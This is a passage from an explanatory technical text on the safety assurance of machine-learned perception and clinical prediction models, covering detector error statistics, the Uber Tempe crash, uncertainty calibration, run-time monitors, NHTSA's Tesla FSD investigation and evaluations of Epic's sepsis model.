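The main practical benefit of the method is that it shows engineers which missing evidence matters most. Its weakest point is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is reasonable for typical cars but fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

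### Ten chances or one

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. The braking car from the earlier examples needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h (14 metres per second). If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 35 metres, the car has 14 metres, or one second, to detect her, which gives the detector ten chances at ten frames a second.

Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians in any one frame, and a pedestrian is in view for ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion encounters. Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises. It misses that person in every frame, including any extra frames from a faster camera, so the overall rate of complete misses is about one in 1,000, which is 10 million times worse.

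An ordinary test would hardly show the difference, because the unrecognisable pedestrians raise the average miss rate per frame only from 10 percent to 10.09 percent. A test set would need about 3,000 different pedestrians for a 95 percent chance of including at least one unrecognisable one, and thousands of frames of the same few people would not help. A requirement on the detector should therefore limit how many pedestrians it misses throughout an encounter, as well as its miss rate per frame. The limit should also apply separately to groups that might be harder to detect, such as wheelchair users or people in dark clothes at night.

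Partial correlation between errors in different frames also matters, because low sun or fog can degrade every frame of an encounter, even when the detector would normally recognise the pedestrian.

The figure of one in 10 billion also assumes that the car brakes after a single detection. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, the highest rate that SMIRK's requirements allow. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the car would brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Waiting for more detections reduces false braking, but uses up some of the ten chances to detect a real pedestrian.

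| The car brakes after | False braking | Ordinary pedestrians detected too late to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 36 times an hour | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two detections in a row | Once in 28 hours | 1 in 16,000 |
| Three detections in a row | Once in 28,000 hours | 1 in 190 |
| Any three detections within a second | Once in about 770 hours | 1 in 2.7 million |

These figures assume that missed detections and false detections are both independent from frame to frame. The last rule produces far fewer late detections than a rule of three in a row, because one missed frame does not restart the count. SMIRK reduces false braking in another way, by letting its camera check affect braking only when the radar has found an object less than four seconds from a collision. No rule in the table helps the one pedestrian in 1,000 whom the detector never recognises. Waiting for more frames also does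 not help if a false detection persists, as it might with a bicycle painted on the back of a van.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified her and what path it predicted for her.

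| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
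| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, so it would have met a requirement to detect objects at 50 metres. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. A few successive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

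Jha and colleagues call this a "flickering" identification. They blame it partly on how the tracker switched between sensors, but the NTSB's record attributes every classification after the first to the lidar. The record fits better with their broader criticism that the software let each new reading override what the system had already learned. They argue that an object's past movement should have limited how far one reading could change the prediction.

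The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second). With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 39 metres to stop. The software did not brake then because it predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

The decision function then added its own errors. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. But Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, which they called "action suppression", before any emergency braking so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause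 began.

The design also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, longer than the time left. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 39 mph.

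On that road the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. If it had braked that hard 0.2 seconds after the system recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 14 mph. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. The NTSB found that switching it off removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

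The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing causes. Uber had relied on the operator to make up for known weaknesses in perception and braking, but had no effective way to make sure she was watching the road.

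After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. According to NTSB, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software in a simulation. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it does not show how much any single correction contributed because the new version included other changes too.

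## Reducing the risk from perception errors

After setting a limit on missed pedestrians, an engineer can make errors less frequent with better data and additional sensors. Other measures alert the system when an output is less reliable. Cautious driving then limits the harm from the remaining errors. None of these measures covers every case, and several can fail without any visible sign.

### Data for each scenario

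A network trained for a low average error can still do badly in rare situations. The National Academies committee therefore proposes that developers start from a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, that together cover the operational domain. For each scenario and each ML component, engineers would specify how much data to collect and how varied it must be. They would set stricter error limits where an error would do more harm, and could give errors in those scenarios more weight during training.

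Engineers plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much data they need. Suppose a detector trained on 10,000 images of people crossing at night misses 8 percent of them, and each tenfold increase in data halves the miss rate. The detector would need 100,000 images to reach 4 percent and 10 million to reach 1 percent. At some point, catching the remaining errors elsewhere in the design costs less than collecting more data. If the curve flattens before the target, more images of the same kind will not help. The remaining errors then come from sensor noise, labelling mistakes or things the camera cannot see, and engineers need a better sensor or cleaner labels.

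The main benefit is that testing exposes weaknesses. A network that does well on average but misses people at night, for example, will fail the night test. However, the catalogue of scenarios can be incomplete. Engineers can list most of what a warehouse robot will encounter, but not everything that happens on a city street. If nobody lists a scenario, there is no data or test for it, so engineers discover the gap only when a car encounters it. The committee suggests that several teams write the requirements independently and treats close agreement as a good sign. This helps less if the teams have similar experience and overlook the same things.

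### Different kinds of sensor

Jha and colleagues find it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, since low sun on a camera or reflections on radar can disrupt one sensor without affecting the other. They see no reason to assume this of several networks that use the same camera. Fog in front of that camera affects them all, and networks trained on the same data are likely to have the same weaknesses where that data is lacking. Using several networks still tends to improve accuracy, and disagreement between them is a useful warning, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the output is right.

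Even different sensors may fail together. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 encounters, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this argument naive because no feasible test could confirm that the failures are independent. They also note that some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and mention an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the victim several yards. If one encounter in 100,000 is so hard that both systems fail, the joint failure rate is at least a thousand times higher than the multiplied figure.

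Engineers can look for the more common shared failures by counting how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian in tests. In the earlier example, the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian about ten times in a million test encounters. Finding 200 joint misses would show that the same conditions cause both sensors to fail.

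The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If the car brakes when either one detects a pedestrian, it misses only the people whom both miss, but it reacts to the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both do, it reacts to fewer false alarms but misses about 1.1 percent of pedestrians, more than with the camera alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers have better ways of merging sensor data than the car in Tempe used, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

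### Calibrated uncertainty

A decision function can take uncertainty into account only if the perception function reports it accurately. A perception function is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated detector is right in nine out of ten cases where it gives a probability of 90 percent. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Most image classifiers convert their raw scores into numbers that add up to one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this conversion was not designed to give meaningful probabilities and often makes the network overconfident.

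One remedy is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide the raw scores by a single number. They choose this number so that the resulting probabilities match the frequencies in a separate set of labelled examples. They need little data because there is only one number to choose.

Conformal prediction goes further and replaces the single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier sorts objects into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and others, and the engineers want the set to contain the right label 99 percent of the time. They proceed as follows:

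1. Collect 999 labelled objects that played no part in training.
2. For each object, subtract from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A score near 1 means the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For each new object, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.92, or 8 percent.

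If the network gives a new object a 55 percent chance of being a pedestrian, 35 percent of being a cyclist, 7 percent of being a vehicle and 3 percent of being something else, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". The car should then choose an action that is safe for both.

The guarantee follows from how the scores are ranked. If the new object comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 percent chance of falling within the first 990. With *n* calibration examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee holds for any network, but a poor one will produce large sets that are of little use to the car.

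This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A set of 999 video frames showing the same 20 pedestrians violates this assumption, and so does a change in the weather. Suppose 2 percent of the calibration images show fog, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 80 percent of the foggy images and 99.4 percent of the clear ones. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 99 percent, but on a foggy morning, when every image is foggy, it drops to 80 percent.

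Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but they need at least 99 foggy examples for a 99 percent guarantee, and the car must be able to detect fog. The guarantee also applies only to objects that the detector has found and labels on its list, so a pedestrian the detector misses gets no set of labels.

Poor calibration is quick to detect in predictions of movement. The National Academies committee notes that within a few seconds of predicting where other road users will go, a car can observe where they went. If the predicted regions should contain the true position 99 percent of the time but do so only 95 percent of the time, the software can widen them. A car has no comparable way to check how it classified an object it has already passed.

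Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that uncertainty estimates are often high enough to trigger safety measures too frequently. One remedy they describe is to combine estimates from several moments. This should help when the uncertainty comes from one blurred frame, but less when fog degrades every frame.

### Novelty detectors

Calibration cannot make a network correctly label a kind of object it has never learned. The National Academies committee therefore wants each ML component to have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when the input is unlike the training data. One common design uses a second network that compresses each image and then rebuilds it. Because this second network was trained only on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and a large difference between the original and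 the copy triggers the alarm. Another design compares the main network's internal activity with patterns recorded during training.

Jha and colleagues consider such methods prudent, though they note that an attacker can often defeat them by changing a few pixels. Ferreira and colleagues raise the more basic objection that unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A pedestrian detector may recognise someone in an unusual coat yet miss someone in an ordinary street scene. They would judge such methods by how many wrong outputs they catch rather than how many unusual images they flag.

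Novelty detectors are also unusually difficult to test. If engineers can collect examples of an unfamiliar object, they will normally want to train the main network on them, and the object will then no longer be unfamiliar. The National Academies committee suggests keeping some examples out of training to use as test novelties. Suppose engineers hold back examples of ten kinds of object, including prams, horses and mobility scooters, and the detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of the examples. That figure predicts performance on the road only if the ten kinds are representative of the unfamiliar objects cars will meet later.

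Nobody can test this assumption before deployment, because the test would require a sample of future novelties, some of which do not exist yet. Testing the detector on more kinds of object would broaden the evidence, but the result would still depend on this assumption. An assessor should therefore treat the 95 percent as a result about known objects, and ask how the manufacturer will find the novelties that the detector misses in service.

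Near misses, drivers' interventions and disagreements between sensors are better sources than alarm logs for finding inputs that a novelty detector fails to flag. When the detector fails, the main network gives a wrong answer and no alarm sounds, so the log has no record of the failure. The committee regards collecting such cases and retraining on them as a requirement for any system that works in an open environment.

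### Detectors for leaving the operational domain

A novelty detector reacts to unfamiliar inputs, which can occur even in the conditions the system was designed for. A domain detector checks whether the system is still operating in those conditions. For example, if a car may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, satellite positioning can confirm that it is on a motorway, and a camera can check for daylight, fog and rain.

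The National Academies committee proposes that engineers train such a detector by "surrounding" the domain with examples of every way the car might leave it, such as dusk, thickening fog or a slip road into a town. They then set the alarm threshold so that the detector catches almost every departure without too many false alarms. The committee considers this easier to evaluate than novelty detection. The engineers have a written definition of the domain, so they know what to look for, and an independent team can collect its own test examples. The result still depends on how well the examples cover the conditions outside the domain.

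Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing driving into much narrower domains, which they call micro-ODDs, such as driving in traffic or on an open highway. Recognising which micro-ODD the car is in might be simple enough to do without ML, or with ML that engineers can reasonably trust.

A warning's timing matters as much as its accuracy. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. An alarm that sounds only after the cameras have lost the vehicle ahead is therefore likely to be too late, even though it would pass a test that only counts alarms.

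### Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does much of the driving but requires the driver to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the regulator's description of FSD as relying only on cameras to detect what is on the road. Its "degradation detection" system should warn the driver when visibility is too poor, which makes it a kind of domain detector.

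The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, on 17 October 2024, after several crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it began the next stage, an engineering analysis, to assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency was also looking into six more crashes that might be related.

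NHTSA's preliminary findings, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, were that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alarm meant to compensate for perception failures therefore failed in the same conditions as perception. Tesla updated the alarm after the fatal crash, but according to Jalopnik the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

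This evidence does not show how often the alarm fails. There is no published count of how many times FSD encountered fog or glare, or how often it warned the driver correctly, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The evidence also does not prove that radar, which FSD stopped using in 2021, would have prevented the crashes. Jalopnik argues that radar might have helped, since fog and glare have little effect on it. When Tesla dropped radar, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that radar was adding more noise than information. Radar would at least have given the software a second kind of measurement to compare with the cameras.

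In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about FSD's potential failure to detect poor visibility and warn drivers in time. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a report by Electrek, the letter contains 24 requests and Tesla has until 12 August to respond. One request reportedly concerns an internal Tesla document about radar. The letter is part of an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

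### Run-time monitors

A perception monitor watches an ML component during operation and triggers a response when the component's output looks unsafe. Novelty detectors can serve as monitors, but many other designs exist. Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors mainly by what the monitors observe.

| What the monitor observes | What it looks for | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image before the network processes it | Noise, water drops, abnormal light | Finds sensor faults and bad weather; works with any network | Simple versions miss unfamiliar objects; does not know where this network is weak |
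| Activity inside the network | Patterns that did not occur in training | Reflects what the network has learned | Results vary with the dataset and the layer chosen; can need a lot of computing |
| The confidence of the output | Low or unusual scores | Cheap and easy to add | Better at finding unusual inputs than actual errors |
| Successive outputs | Objects that flicker or change implausibly | Needs no second sensor | Cannot catch an error that stays the same from frame to frame |
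| Another sensor | Disagreement about position or shape | Can reveal missed objects | Simple signals cannot check what kind of object it is |

A network can also estimate its own reliability. In one popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off different parts each time. Widely varying outputs indicate high uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that provably accurate reliability estimates take too long to compute for real-time use, while the faster approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

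They also do not rank the monitors, because published studies use different tests and reach conflicting results. In an earlier comparison by Ferreira, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

A common measure of a monitor is the share of wrong outputs it catches when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of correct ones. Suppose a monitor scores 90 percent on this measure, and one in 1,000 of a detector's 36,000 outputs an hour is wrong. Each hour, the monitor would catch about 32 of the 36 errors but also reject about 1,800 correct outputs, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be genuine. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, and a driver would soon ignore the warnings. A safety requirement for a monitor should therefore limit false alarms per hour of driving as well as the share of errors missed.

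The response to an alarm is often harder to design than the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues find that most studies stop at raising a flag. They describe several possible responses:

- Switch to a simpler controller that does not need the doubtful output. For a car that depends on cameras, such a controller may not exist.
- Hand control to a person, which is dangerous if the situation requires a fast reaction.
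- Brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.
- Use a backup sensor, or clean up the image if the cause is known, such as haze.
- Fall back to a broader label, for example "vehicle" when the network cannot tell a car from a truck.

The right response to a perception error depends on its cause. A backup sensor can compensate for a dirty lens, but not for a classifier that has no label for the animal on the road. In that case, the response must not rely on getting a better classification.

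For these reasons, a monitor needs testing inside the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers ran the same simulated drives with and without a monitor to measure the crashes avoided and the driving time lost. They also cite work in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

### Predicting the next sensor reading

Perception software usually turns each new sensor image into a list of objects, then uses the list to update the world model. Jha and colleagues propose reversing this process through predictive processing, in which the world model predicts each sensor's next reading and the sensor's software returns the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The system makes a small correction when the difference is small, but treats a large difference as a "surprise" and looks for the cause.

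An established method called the Kalman filter combines a model's estimate of a simple quantity, such as position, with a sensor's measurement, and gives more weight to the more certain of the two. Suppose the model places a pedestrian 3.0 metres from the kerb, with a standard deviation (typical error) of 0.1 metres, and the camera measures 3.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The filter moves the model's estimate towards the camera's by 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²), or one fifth, of the difference, which gives 3.08 metres. If the camera instead measures 6 metres, the difference is 3 metres, more than 13 times the typical difference of 0.22 metres. An error in the sensor or the model is then far more likely than ordinary noise, and the filter should not simply average the two values.

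Predictive processing extends this idea to objects' types and intentions. The model can hold two explanations of the same object at once, such as a cyclist riding along the lane and a pedestrian crossing it. Each explanation implies a different position in the next frame, and the system favors the one whose prediction has the smaller error. The software in the Tempe car instead discarded the woman's past movement whenever her classification changed.

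Jha and colleagues distinguish surprises by how many sensors report them and how long they last. If a single sensor's readings briefly conflict with the prediction, the system can ignore them for a few frames and rely on the prediction instead. If the sun keeps dazzling the cameras, the car might move into the shade of a truck. If readings from many sensors conflict with the model, the world has probably changed, and the system has to revise or rebuild the model. The method can also reveal an object that no detector recognises. For example, when an overturned truck blocks the view, the vehicles behind it disappear from the camera image although the model predicts they should still be there.

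The main weakness is a consistent blind spot. If the detector never sees red cars, the world model contains none, so it predicts none and the detector reports none. The prediction errors stay small until the vehicle hits a red car. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point with white trucks against clouds, and expect a mixture of sensors to reduce the problem. Jha and colleagues would search for blind spots in simulation, where engineers know what is present and can compare it with the model the software builds. They suggest a few million simulated miles, with rain and fog added. Such a test will miss any blind spot that the simulator doesn't reproduce, for example if real red paint confuses the camera but simulated paint does not.

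Trusting the model too much is also risky. A pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road produces a large error, and software that treats that error as a sensor fault for several frames loses time it may need for braking. The threshold and the waiting time therefore need the same kind of analysis as the number of detections the car requires before it brakes.

The arguments for predictive processing are still mostly theoretical. Jha and colleagues presented no case study, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest assurance for the approach. They expect it to reduce how often a simpler emergency system must intervene, not to replace that system.

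### Caution as a safeguard

The world model can be inaccurate in some respects as long as it is "safely approximate", the standard of Jha and colleagues described earlier. If *S*(*M*) is the set of actions that are safe according to the model and *S*(*W*) is the set that are safe in the world, then *S*(*M*) must be a subset of *S*(*W*).

Suppose a detector can misplace a pedestrian by up to 50 centimetres. If the model adds a 50-centimetre margin on every side of the space where she was detected, the enlarged space contains her, and any path that avoids it also avoids her. Just recording her as 50 centimetres closer to the car would be cautious for braking, but a car that steered around that recorded position might still hit her.

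Jha and colleagues call objects that the model includes although the sensors cannot see them "ghosts", such as a possible vehicle behind a truck. The car then avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if the vehicle were there. Software can work out where a ghost might be by calculating which areas are out of view. It cannot do the same for a person in plain sight whom the detector has missed, so a cautious model does not replace measures against missed detections.

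Jha and colleagues argue that such additions can only make the model safer, because they reduce the car's options. This holds only while a safe option remains. If ghosts and wide margins rule out every path, the car has to do something unsafe under the model, and stopping in a fast lane may be the worst choice.

Slowing down is often better, because it gives the sensors more time to identify an object. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects an object 100 metres ahead but cannot identify it until it is 40 metres away. With half a second to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed until it identifies the object as a person, it will hit that person at more than 70 km/h. If it brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the object, it will have slowed to about 73 km/h at 40 metres and can just stop in time.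 If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the car has lost only a few seconds.

The National Academies committee would add other measures, such as turning up the headlights at night and keeping well away from an unfamiliar object that looks able to move. These work only if the perception function indicates when its output is uncertain. If a detector confidently labels a person as a plastic bag, its output will not trigger the car to slow down.

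Too much caution has its own risks, and Ferreira and colleagues reject a rule that would stop the car for every object it senses. The evidence on how dangerous needless braking is is mixed. SMIRK's developers treated it as one of their system's two main hazards. But according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended its investigation on 2 July because it had found little demonstrated hazard. Sudden hard braking in front of a close follower is much more dangerous than easing off early, so engineers should count the two separately when they measure the risks of caution.

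## How machine-learned advice leads to harm

Software that advises a doctor or a pilot can contribute to harm even when it assesses the situation accurately. A nurse may dismiss a correct alert, or a hospital may choose the wrong treatment in response to a correct prediction. Testing the software on stored data will not reveal either problem.

| Route to harm | Example | Would a more accurate model help? |
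|---|---|---|
| Bad advice followed | A doctor gives a dose that the software recommended in error | Yes, though people may check a more reliable tool less |
| Good advice ignored | A nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert | Only if staff come to trust it |
| Silence taken as reassurance | A radiologist looks less carefully at an unmarked scan | Partly, for the same reason as with bad advice |
| Too many alerts | Staff overlook a true alarm among many false ones | Yes, if it gives fewer false alarms |
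| Correct prediction, wrong action | A hospital sends home a patient whose low risk depended on intensive care | No |
| Badly chosen objective | Developers train the software to match billing records | No, it would match the wrong target more closely |
| Loss of skill | A doctor finds fewer growths when the tool is switched off | No, and it may make things worse |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains two terms that human factors researchers use. Someone who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, and someone who misses a problem that the software did not flag makes an error of omission.

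### A correct prediction and the wrong action

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods tested produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

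The rule described a real pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the case.

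The model had estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), the risk of death for someone with asthma who gets the care such patients normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit the patient needs P(death | asthma, sent home). About 11 percent of the patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose the death rate was 6 percent for those with asthma, but would have been 25 percent if hospitals had sent them home. A model that predicted 6 percent would be correct, but a hospital that sent these patients home because of that prediction would cause 19 extra deaths per 100 patients.

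An accuracy test cannot reveal this error, because the patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A model therefore does better on the test if it scores asthma patients as low risk. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

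The project team still decided against using the networks on patients. It knew ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining without asthma patients, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gave each factor a visible weight that someone could change.

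Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also scored patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, which they suspect has the same cause. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which are hard to read, so the readable model was no less accurate on this data. However, being able to read a model helps only if the reader finds the pattern odd, and a less surprising one could go unnoticed.

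### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate. An alert flags 80 percent of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 percent of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). It produces 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30 percent of its alarms are right.

If the hospital installs the same alert on wards where only 10 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, it will produce 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. About 7 percent of its alarms will be right, though the model has not changed. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of patients who will deteriorate, the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). To get back to 30 percent on these wards, the alert would need a specificity of about 98 percent.

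When false alarms are frequent, staff also learn that an alarm usually means nothing. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an early sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The hospital's team built a replacement with a threshold set to limit false alarms. It caught 76 percent of cases, short of the 80 percent the team had wanted.

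### The evidence on Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan team published an independent test in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

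Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. For every 1,000 stays, the model raised alerts on about 180, about 22 of them correctly, and missed about 47 of the 70 stays with sepsis. The team had excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since staff learn nothing new from an alert at that point.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. Epic also calculated that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about 7 percent of the sepsis cases, the same share that the researchers presented as disappointing. The threshold does not explain the low AUC, because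 AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases missed, which was already two thirds.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had adjusted it, while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

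In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston without adjusting it locally. Staff there did not see its scores, so the alerts could not influence how they treated patients.

| Test | Version | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
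| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues, same patients | Second, adjusted | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counted per hospital stay | Second, not adjusted | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counted per prediction | Second, not adjusted | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same hospitals. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. For the per-stay count, Tuttle and colleagues took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. For the per-prediction count, they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score. The per-prediction count is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears, and it showed 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues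 found a similar burden, with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours.

The two teams reach different conclusions about muting, in which the software sends no more alerts about a patient for some hours after an alert. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alarms suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts therefore needs to measure how many true alerts it suppresses.

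Results also varied between groups of patients, and not always as the base-rate calculation predicts. At the Boston hospitals, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet a smaller share of the older patients' alerts were correct (14 percent against 23 percent). The calculation assumes a fixed specificity, but the model's specificity was 99 percent for the younger group and 68 percent for the older group, probably because many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons. A hospital therefore cannot work out how many false alarms to expect by taking another hospital's results and adjusting only for the share of patients with sepsis.

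Wong and colleagues did not study whether the second version saves lives. Their figures also exclude sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because the software gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Training for the wrong goal

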